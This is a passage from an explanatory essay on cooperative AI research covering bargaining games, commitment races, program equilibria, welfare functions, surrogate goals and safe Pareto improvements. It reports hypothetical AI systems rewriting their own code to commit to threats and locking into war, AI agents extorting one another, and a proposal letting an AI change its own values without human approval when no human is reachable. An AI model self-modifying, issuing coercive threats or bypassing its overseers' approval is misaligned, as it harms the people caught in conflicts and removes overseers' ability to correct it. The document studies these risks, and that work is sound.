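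The calculation assumes that the parties agree on how strength translates into chances of winning and on how likely each is to be strong. Clifton suggests that a trusted third party might estimate both from public data, but then the parties have to agree on whom to trust. The costs of war may also be private information.

Powell doubts that private information explains long wars, since after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. In an experiment by Kai Quek that Clifton cites, players in a war game went to war much more often when they couldn't enforce commitments. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects private information and commitment problems to be especially likely between people and AI systems, partly because AI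 capabilities are hard to measure.

These explanations do not require malicious machines. In the March 2021 update *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, Clifton added two more ways that well-aligned agents can come into conflict: mistaken observations, as when a false alarm looks like a nuclear launch, and commitments that cannot all be honoured. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges likewise argued that aligning AI systems with their principals would not sufficiently address the risk that they fail to strike a bargain. The Center therefore considered alignment insufficient, but it does not follow that the agents need to care about each other.

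### Careful commitments

Clifton's remedy is to look for *peaceful bargaining strategies*, which do not lead to destructive conflict and which rational agents prefer to strategies that do. In the outline of the version that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted in instalments, the wording is that "each agent prefers" the peaceful option. Under both wordings, the test is what the parties themselves want, which makes this a clear case of the mutual-gains view.

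One such strategy starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here each player can either hold back or commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. Clifton's payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column holds back | Column threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row threatens** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

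There are two equilibria in which one player threatens and the other yields. In a third, the *mixed* equilibrium, both choose at random. Suppose Column threatens with probability q. Row then gets −q on average by holding back and (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, by threatening. Row is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so each player threatens one time in ten and expects −0.1. Both threaten, and both carry out their threats, one time in a hundred. These clashes account for the entire expected loss, because the gains and losses from one-sided threats cancel out.

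Any peaceful deal worth more than −0.1 to each player is therefore better for both. Clifton proposes that each player commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a certain split of the prize. If the prize is worth 1, Row gets p and Column gets 1 − p. With these payoffs, every split is worth more than −0.1 to each player, even one that gives Row nothing, so the players still need a rule for choosing a split. Economists have proposed several such rules, which Clifton treats as welfare functions that the parties could agree to maximize. If both players use the same rule, they both prefer making these conditional commitments to playing the original game.

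Clifton calls the scheme "brittle". It fails if the players use different rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, although a commitment to a longer bargaining procedure might be more robust. The scheme also assumes that each player expects −0.1 without a deal, which Clifton says only "may be reasonable". A player confident of being first to threaten expects 1 and so has no reason to settle for half the prize.

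The payoffs also exclude harm to anyone outside the game. If each player lost 1,000 in a clash instead of 10, each would threaten only one time in a thousand, and the expected loss would fall to 0.001. Harm to outsiders doesn't make threats rarer in this way unless a player cares about them. An altruistic target might count that harm as its own loss, but an indifferent threatener would not. The Center's concern for suffering therefore gives it a reason to want a peaceful deal beyond the players' own reasons.

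### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, so both drivers want to do this first. Clifton takes the name for this problem from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), which argues that agents who judge actions purely by their consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. Each of two such agents therefore has reason to commit before the other does, even though both would benefit from learning more first.

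In the main example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies, meaning only to defend themselves. Each counts any demand above a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas for the fair share. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that advanced systems would not be so foolish. He answers that the pressure to commit early may lead them to decide before they are wise enough to decide well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rare in human society. He replies that a machine could bind itself simply by changing its code, that others might believe its commitment more easily, and that some machines would be hard to retaliate against. He adds that people fight more in places without a government, and relations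 between powerful AI systems may be similar. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

Whether a superintelligent AI could escape commitment races remains unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that it could. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

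The race to commit first is a problem whether agents aim at mutual gains or at being prosocial. Skilled dealmakers have a motive to commit early, and making them care only about their principals does not remove it. A prosocial agent would not be safe either if it had committed to punishing unfairness and had its own idea of what is fair.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems may have an advantage over people because they might be able to inspect one another's code. Clifton describes Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 result about *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

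Both programs then cooperate, and with Clifton's payoffs each player gets −1. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects, and Column can get no more than −2. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Two players who each promised to cooperate if the other did could keep their promises by both defecting. Submitting identical programs avoids this problem, because the only possible outcome is that both cooperate.

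Requiring the code to match exactly is so strict that two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit a program that always defects, so the method makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Clifton also asks what happens when the players see only part of each other's code, or when nothing proves that each robot will press the button its code has chosen.

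Self-interested agents might also cooperate without seeing each other's code. Clifton repeats an example, based on one by Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who care only about their own bank balances receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives $2 to every other participant, or D, which gives $5 to the person answering. If all answer C they get $38 each, and if all answer D they get $5 each. No participant can influence the others, so each is $5 better off with D whatever the rest do. But the letter explains that Hofstadter chose all 20 for their rationality. A participant who expects the others to reason as she does may take her own choice of C as evidence that they will choose C too. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to act on such evidence.

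### When better commitments make better threats

If a target refuses to give in, a rational threatener gains nothing by using resources to carry out the threat. The target can work this out in advance and ignore the threat. A commitment device removes this protection because the threatener can no longer back down. Clifton therefore warns that better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more effective and more likely. Clifton also notes an argument that naive use of idealized models of rationality did more harm than good in some Cold War strategy.

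Human law enforces only some commitments. Courts enforce contracts, which seems to have made large gains from trade possible. But the law typically does not let a blackmailer make a threat credible by publicly asking to be locked up if he fails to carry it out. Clifton wonders what would happen to society if people could commit to anything.

Openness can also either prevent or encourage dangerous commitments. A country that watches another closely is likely to notice a doomsday device being built before the device can support a threat. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

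The agenda leaves open whether commitment does more to open new ways to cooperate or to make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's new agenda, published in April 2026, still said it could do either. This is the most serious doubt about the mutual-gains view on its own terms, because its goal is to improve the ability to make believable promises.

### Overseers and the agents they send

Much of the agenda concerns *delegates*, AI systems that gather resources or provide security on behalf of human overseers. Someone who wants to pressure an overseer can threaten what the delegate needs for its work, such as its resources or its ability to keep the overseer alive and comfortable, or threaten things the overseer values for their own sake. Clifton thinks threats against an overseer's deepest values might be much worse, and wants to steer threateners towards threats with lower stakes.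 One proposal is surrogate goals, which an agent adopts so that threats target something harmless.

Human overseers have their own bargaining habits. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair offers, even though a small sum is better than nothing. Clifton points out that this amounts to carrying out a threat after it has failed. AI systems that take orders from people, or learn by imitating them, might do the same in disputes with far more at stake. Clifton suggests including bargaining advice in a manual for overseers, and asks whether AI agents trained together would develop similar habits without learning them from people.

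In the March 2021 update, Clifton also asked what the agents themselves should want. Bargaining methods are little use to a misaligned agent that doesn't want to use them, while agents that strongly want an efficient agreement might work out good methods on their own. Clifton therefore wanted AI systems to have a motive to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation, and to keep it even if their other goals went wrong. One way to do this would be to search during training for situations in which an agent fails to cooperate. The Center was also studying how agents might come to value harming others. In human evolution, a taste for punishment or a willingness to accept a loss to hurt a rival may have been useful, and some ways of training AI systems together could favor similar traits.

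This moves the agenda towards designing preferences, though its aim falls short of a prosocial agent. In the formula u_own + w · u_other, an agent that enjoys harming others has a negative w. Clifton wants at least to keep w from falling below zero and to give agents a strong aversion to disaster. An agent with w = 0 and such an aversion could still bargain very hard.

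## Welfare functions and surrogate goals in the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda

Clifton's interest in what agents should want dates back to the agenda itself, which includes two relevant proposals. In the first, agents bargain over a joint score for outcomes and then maximize that score instead of their own rewards. The second gives an agent a goal that its principal does not share, so that other parties threaten that goal instead of the principal's real interests. The joint score can be a step towards prosocial agents, depending on which score the parties choose. The added goal looks like one too, but it is there for the principal's own benefit.

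### Bargaining over what to maximize

Clifton sketches a framework for two learning agents. V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards that the two parties expect from a given pair of policies. Before acting, the agents or their overseers simulate different pairs and bargain over which welfare function to use to score them. Each agent then plays its half of the highest-scoring pair.

Each agent also needs a *switching rule*, which determines when it stops cooperating, and a punishment policy to switch to. The tit-for-tat learners of 2017 fit this scheme, with the sum of rewards as their welfare function. In the harshest punishment, called *grim trigger* in game theory, an agent that detects cheating keeps its partner's reward as low as it can from then on. Two grim-trigger agents that can see each other's observations and actions are in equilibrium, because neither gains by cheating. Clifton nevertheless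 considers grim trigger an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation and notes that it does poorly in studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests training more forgiving punishments and choosing among them at random, which makes the agent harder to exploit.

The bargaining starts from a *disagreement point*, written (d₁, d₂), which is what each party expects to get if they reach no deal. Clifton suggests estimating it as either the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does, or what it would earn if both agents learned independently. The choice can change the disagreement point. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, a player can guarantee itself only −1, by holding back, but it expects −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

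### Four rules and three outcomes

Clifton lists four welfare functions, most of them from the economics of bargaining. V₁* and V₂* are the best payoffs the two parties could each get from any pair of policies.

| Rule | What it maximizes |
|---|---|
| **Nash** | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | both payoffs, while keeping the parties' gains in the ratio (V₁* − d₁) : (V₂* − d₂) |
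| **Egalitarian** | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ |
| **Utilitarian** | V₁ + V₂ |

Suppose the parties each get 0 without a deal and can agree on one of three outcomes, worth (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4). Both parties do better under any of the three than without a deal.

| Outcome | Sum | Nash product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(10, 1)** | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| **(6, 3)** | 9 | **18** | 3 |
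| **(4, 4)** | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule picks (10, 1), the Nash rule (6, 3) and the egalitarian rule (4, 4). Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the first party should gain 2.5 times as much as the second, because their best possible payoffs are 10 and 4. None of the outcomes has that ratio, but the parties can reach it by drawing lots with a one-in-six chance of (10, 1) and a five-in-six chance of (6, 3), giving them 6.67 and 2.67 on average. Drawing lots does not change what the other rules pick.

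Every rule is *Pareto-optimal* (its choice leaves no further Pareto improvement) and *impartial* (it does not matter which party is called the first). They differ in three other properties, which Clifton and later Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues set out:

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaffected by payoff units** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Unaffected by irrelevant alternatives** | yes | no | yes | yes |
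| **Extra resources hurt nobody** | no | yes | yes | no |

The same example illustrates these properties. If the second party reports its preferences on a scale three times as large, the outcomes become (10, 3), (6, 9) and (4, 12). The utilitarian rule now picks (4, 12) and the egalitarian rule picks (6, 9), while the other two rules choose as before. If instead (4, 4) becomes unavailable, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to (7.5, 2.25) because the second party's best possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3, although the rule's earlier lottery is still possible. If, in the original example, (10, 1) improves to (10, 2), its Nash product rises to 20 and the Nash rule switches to it, so the second party gets 2 instead of 3 even though no payoff has fallen.

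When the possible payoffs form a convex set, as they do if the parties can draw lots, the Nash rule is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, impartial and unaffected by units or irrelevant alternatives. It can also be justified without appealing to fairness, because when two self-interested parties take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash outcome as they become more patient. Clifton adds that people in experiments often reach agreements that match neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which matters if people will be instructing the AI systems.

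### When a joint score is a bargain

The utilitarian rule is the only one of the four that does not depend on the disagreement point. Suppose the second party could get 2 without a deal, making the disagreement point (0, 2). The Nash rule now picks (4, 4) instead of (6, 3), since the products of the gains are 8 and 6, and the egalitarian rule still picks (4, 4). The utilitarian rule still picks (10, 1), which a self-interested second party would refuse because it would do better without a deal. An agent that plays its part in (10, 1) anyway acts as a prosocial agent with w = 1 would.

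"Jointly maximize welfare" can therefore describe either a contract that self-interested parties would sign or an instruction to be impartial. Clifton's framework is meant as a contract, because the parties choose the welfare function themselves and each stops cooperating if the other cheats. An impartial agent would have less reason to punish a cheating partner, because reducing the partner's reward lowers the sum the agent is trying to raise, unless the punishment gets the partner to cooperate again.

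A self-interested principal might still agree in advance to maximize the sum. If it expects to be in the first party's position as often as the second's, it gets 5.5 on average from (10, 1), compared with 4.5 from (6, 3) and 4 from (4, 4). Over many dealings, the utilitarian rule can therefore be the best bargain for everyone. But whoever is in the weaker position in a particular dealing will want to back out, so the principals need a commitment device. A principal that is always in the weaker position has no reason to agree. A designer that trains its agent to maximize the sum anyway has given it a prosocial objective.

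### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Two companies may train their agents separately and never discuss which welfare function to use. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton and Dafoe, studied what happens when such agents meet.

Their simplest example is a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but like different composers:

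| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, selects a coin toss, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, every impartial rule would select the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues therefore expected problems mainly in asymmetric games, where impartial rules can conflict.

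The experiments tested two kinds of learner, LOLA and a version of the tit-for-tat agent that accepts any welfare function. The games were Coins, an asymmetric version of Coins, and repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Bach or Stravinsky game above. In asymmetric Coins, the players can take a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. The players earn the most in total by always going for cooperation coins, but one benefits more than the other. An inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' running totals, lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

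A result scored 1 if it was the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions in use, and 0 if it was no better than a breakdown of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coins, agents trained separately usually still cooperated. In the asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The table gives the scores of the tit-for-tat agents in asymmetric Coins, with one player's welfare functions in the rows and the other's in the columns.

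| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The clash was severe in only one direction, with a score of 0.12, while the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because the players' positions are unequal. A disadvantaged player that maximizes the sum never asks for extra coins, even though its partner would allow them, so no conflict arises. A disadvantaged player with an inequity-averse function does take extra coins, and a partner that maximizes the sum may treat this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial welfare function.

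The agents marked "both" are *norm-adaptive*. Such an agent starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different one on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed functions. In the table, having one norm-adaptive agent raises the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player is norm-adaptive.

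But flexible agents can be exploited. If one agent accepts either welfare function and the other accepts only the inequity-averse one, they always reach the inequity-averse outcome. Each principal therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but two agents that insist on different functions fail to coordinate. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, if Row insists on Bach and Column on Stravinsky, both get 0, although Row would have got 2 by yielding and Column would have got 1. Stastny and colleagues showed more generally that a policy that reaches efficient outcomes with every kind of partner can't also be part of an equilibrium.

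The numbers are less reliable as a forecast for two reasons. Every agent knew the other's rewards, which real negotiators have reason to hide, and the researchers discarded some training runs, such as those in which agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned the egalitarian outcome. The main finding doesn't depend on either. The agents failed even though their welfare functions counted both players impartially, so telling designers to build prosocial agents would not have prevented the failure, because the designers would also have had to agree on what counts as fair.

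### A goal that exists to be threatened

Caspar Oesterheld had the idea of surrogate goals in 2016 while working at the Center, in work he did not publish, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Clifton explains it with a game between a Threatener, who wants some resources, and a Target, who has them. Target's payoff comes first in each pair:

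| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target does not give in** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Threatener makes no threat, nothing happens. If it makes one and Target gives in, the resources pass to Threatener and nothing is destroyed. If Target refuses, Threatener carries out the threat, which leaves Target with −10 and Threatener with −2. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, Threatener threatens and Target gives in. In the other, Target refuses and Threatener makes no threat. If Threatener expects Target to give in while Target expects its refusal to deter the threat, the result is (−10, −2), the worst outcome for both.

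Target now appoints a representative, which might be an AI agent, and gives it an extra goal that Target does not care about. The representative minds losing this surrogate goal exactly as much as it minds harm to Target. Threatening the surrogate goal is also slightly cheaper. The new table lists the payoffs of Target, the representative and Threatener, in that order:

| | Threatens true goal | Threatens surrogate goal | Does not threaten |
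|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Representative does not give in** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

Target loses 5 by giving in, whichever goal Threatener threatens, because the resources are gone in either case. If the representative refuses, Threatener loses 2 by harming the true goal but only 1.9 by harming the surrogate. Threatening the surrogate is therefore never worse for Threatener and sometimes better. Under both kinds of threat, the representative gets −5 if it gives in and −10 if the threat is carried out, so it has no reason to respond differently. For Target itself, the only change is that it loses 0 instead of 10 when Threatener carries out a threat against the surrogate goal.

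Suppose that the representative refuses one threat in five. With a threat against the true goal, Target loses 6 on average and Threatener expects to gain 3.6. With a threat against the surrogate goal, Target loses only 4 and Threatener expects to gain 3.62, so both are better off. The representative puts no weight on Threatener's welfare, and Target changes its agent's goal purely for its own sake, so a surrogate goal belongs to the mutual-gains view. If Target is an altruist whose true goal is to prevent suffering, the people whom Threatener would have harmed also benefit.

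Surrogate goals protect only against the damage done when extortion fails, so Target still loses 5 whenever its representative gives in. Target could instruct its representative never to give in, but Threatener might commit to its threat first, which would put the two back in a commitment race.

### Obstacles to surrogate goals

Clifton lists several difficulties, starting with credibility. Threatener has to believe that the representative really minds losing the surrogate goal. AI systems are unlikely to have goals that outsiders can easily identify, so they would have to signal their goals through their actions, which might interfere with their real work. Clifton suggests that cryptographic methods could let Target prove what the surrogate goal is without revealing how the representative will respond to a threat.

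A representative that cares about its surrogate goal also has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, and so on. Threatener has to lose slightly less from carrying out a threat against each new goal than against the one before. With the numbers above, twenty steps of 0.1 would reduce this loss from 2 to 0, and Threatener would then gain from making threats whenever they had any chance of success. Even a single step makes threats profitable at slightly higher refusal rates. Threatener profits from threatening the true goal if the representative refuses less than about 71.4% of the time, and from threatening the surrogate goal if it refuses less than about 72.5% of the time. If the refusal rate lies between these figures, the surrogate goal leads Threatener to make a threat it would not otherwise have made.

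The representative must also be as likely to give in as Target would have been. If it gives in less often, Threatener does better to threaten the true goal, and if it gives in more often, Target loses more resources.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can meet this last requirement. They wrote 101 scenarios that each contain an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and an equally costly threat to burn $100. The surrogate goal was to prevent the burning of money. They tried four methods:

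- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- further training, or *fine-tuning*, on examples in which the model responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one;
- a three-step procedure, with a separate prompt for each step, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and responds to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals;
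- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the model's usual responses to threats closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the procedure changed its behaviour by 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It also had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. But GPT-3.5, the smallest model, often refused to do the translation and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

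The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old by 2026, so the exact figures matter less than the ranking of the methods. The experiments did not include a threatener deciding whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so they did not test its credibility. The agents also gave equal weight to both kinds of threat, which gives a threatener no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal.

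### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalized the idea of surrogate goals. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the instructions principals give their representatives in a way that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game. The principals don't need to predict the outcome or agree on probabilities.

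In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default both countries raise armies, because a country without one loses 5 to an armed neighbour, which gains 5. The countries could instead instruct their commissions to raise no army and to treat both demanding the desert as if it were as bad as war. The table gives the countries' payoffs.

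| | With armies | Without armies | What the commissions are told it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first and last columns are the same, so the commissions face the same decision as before and should make the same choices. The only change is that a clash now leads to a harmless dispute instead of a war. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that principals whose programs can read each other can sustain any such improvement as an equilibrium if the default outcome gives each principal at least what it could guarantee itself.

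The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is strictly worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. People don't always satisfy the second assumption. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the names and context of the options can help players settle on one outcome. A commission that knows no soldiers will die may also find it easier to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters should count as part of the game. This resolves the mathematical problem, but a country still has to make its commission care about an imaginary war as much as a real one. Surrogate goals, a special case of safe Pareto improvements in which only one side changes its representative's instructions, raise the same difficulty.

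Later work has explored more ways to make such changes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that the other side can check after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies someone who chooses which game other people will play and may judge the results by their own standards. A regulator that cares about the whole population could therefore use the same mathematics as a self-interested principal.

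*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) includes a proposal that uses payments to an outside investor. In its example, a game of Chicken, two daring players would lose 9 each, a total of −18, while every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The players first make symbolic choices that stand for daring and swerving, and commit to real actions based on them. If both symbolically dare, they play an outcome worth 6 and pay the investor 24, so each still ends up with −9. Their decision is therefore as risky as before, but they can sell the investor the right to that payment in advance. If each dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the highest the game allows.

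Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Safe Pareto improvements existed much more often, and were larger, when players could make payments to each other. But payments also gave players more to disagree about, because there may be several improvements and each player may prefer a different one.

### Whether self-interested agents would agree

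Parties with different ideas of fairness can thus still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. In the Center's 2026 plan for this work, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni nevertheless considers these improvements unusually robust, because the parties can benefit without agreeing on how to divide what they are negotiating over. His examples also leave each side's demands unchanged, so neither loses bargaining power.

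An agent that expects an improvement to soften conflict might, however, demand more in the first place, much as an insured driver might take more risks. Its counterparts would then have reason to refuse. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that they might impose:

- *Participation independence* means that the agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins in.
- *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not join.

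For example, an agent that demands 60% of a prize from everyone satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would refuse to join. It is not yet clear which condition counterparts would insist on.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate. If their original demands would lead to an inefficient outcome, they move to one that is better for both. DiGiovanni reports that under certain conditions self-interested agents will each choose to do this, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The conditions include participation independence, commitments that the agents make independently of each other, and the belief that a counterpart who refuses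 to renegotiate will not bargain harder as a result. The agents must also be able to verify what the others would have done in other circumstances, which is a demanding requirement for systems whose goals are hard to read.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that people or early AI systems might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer concerned about alignment might strictly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. The developer would then have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applies and to adopt only a harmless goal.

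## Open Problems in Cooperative AI: joint gains with preferences taken as given

Dafoe and colleagues mostly take agents' goals as given, whereas Clifton and DiGiovanni would let a principal alter its agent's goals when the change protects the principal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes a research field, so it covers a wider range of topics than the Center on Long-Term Risk does, from language translation to voting systems, and offers little new mathematics. Its most careful statements favour the mutual-gains view, though a few passages do not fit that view, and a reader can also find sentences that support making agents prosocial.

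### What belongs to the field

Dafoe and colleagues wanted "Cooperative AI" to have a technically precise scope, because otherwise the term might also cover neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They define it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This definition does not require anyone's preferences to change.

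A footnote defines cooperation more exactly, as the players taking a mutually beneficial set of actions when they could have ended up with one that was worse for them. If no worse outcome was possible, they had no opportunity to cooperate.

Dafoe and colleagues are clearest about preferences when they separate their field from alignment. They place alignment "largely outside" Cooperative AI, which "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". Control methods, which researchers turn to when alignment falls short, are not their main concern either. These methods keep the human's preferences dominant whatever the machine's preferences are.

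The weight w that a prosocial agent puts on other people looks like a fundamental preference, so choosing it falls outside the core of the field. But "fundamental" could be read as covering only the principal's preferences. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a selfish principal can gain in the Stag Hunt by sending an agent that cares about its partner, and a surrogate goal also serves a principal who does not share it. In both cases only the agent's goals change. Dafoe and colleagues do not say whether they would count this as taking preferences as given.

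Language models add a complication that few people were considering in 2020. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents come to care about other agents for their own sake, through ideas in the text used in their early training. Someone who takes such an agent's preferences as given might be starting with a prosocial agent that nobody decided to build.

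### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a human principal and a machine *vertical*. The human has "normative priority", so the machine should do what the human wants rather than meet the human halfway. *Horizontal* coordination is between two or more principals, all of whose preferences count. They describe horizontal problems as the heart of Cooperative AI.

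"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" illustrates this with a drawing of two human-AI pairs, with each human placed above the machine to show the human's normative priority. Without AI, the two humans would deal with each other directly. As AI agents become more capable, more of the interaction takes place between the machines, as when fully self-driving cars coordinate on the road.

Even if two AI agents are each perfectly aligned with their own human, so that each pair behaves like a single party, the two pairs can still defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues therefore argue that research on alignment and human-machine interaction pays too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

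A designer who makes an agent prosocial by raising w from 0 to 0.5 changes what it does for its own principal (the vertical relation) in the hope of improving what happens between principals (the horizontal one). Under the division that Dafoe and colleagues propose, this is a matter for alignment researchers. Cooperative AI covers ways to improve dealings between principals that keep each agent loyal to its own.

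### Four capabilities that selfish agents can use

Dafoe and colleagues group what helps parties cooperate into four categories: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They treat the first three mainly as skills of agents, and institutions as the rules and social structures around those agents.

Their example of understanding has two researchers, Row and Column, choosing between problem C and problem D. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs, with Row's first:

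| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row picks D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better working on problem C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. But if Row does not know what Column wants and expects Column to choose D, Row will choose D. Column then chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when they could have had 1 each.

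Suppose Row thinks that Column will pick C with probability p. Picking C is then worth 1.1p − 0.1 to Row and picking D is worth 1 − p, so Row picks C only if p is above about 0.52. Once Row learns Column's payoffs, Row knows that Column will pick C, and so picks C too. Kindness would help much less, because even if Row cared about Column's payoff as much as its own, the threshold would fall only to about 0.42, and a kind but badly informed Row could still choose D.

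More understanding can also reduce cooperation. Suppose two self-interested agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times. An agent that knows this will defect in the third round, when it has no future cooperation to protect. If it also knows that its partner knows, it expects the partner to defect in the third round whatever happens, so it defects in the second. With one more layer of such knowledge, it defects in the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation does not break down completely if the agents have fewer layers of knowledge than there are rounds. They also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly. Two prosocial agents with w above 1/3 would cooperate in all three rounds however much they knew, so the prosocial aim does better here.

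Communication is harder when interests conflict, because each side may gain by lying. One answer is a *costly signal*, an action that reveals information because faking it isn't worth the effort. The standard example is a student's good grade in a hard course. Every student would like an employer to think them able, so an employer learns nothing from students who merely say they are. Suppose the employer pays 3 extra for the grade, and earning it takes effort worth 1 to an able student and 5 to anyone else. Able students gain 2 by earning the grade and the others would lose 2, so only able students earn it, and the employer can trust the signal even if no student cares about honesty.

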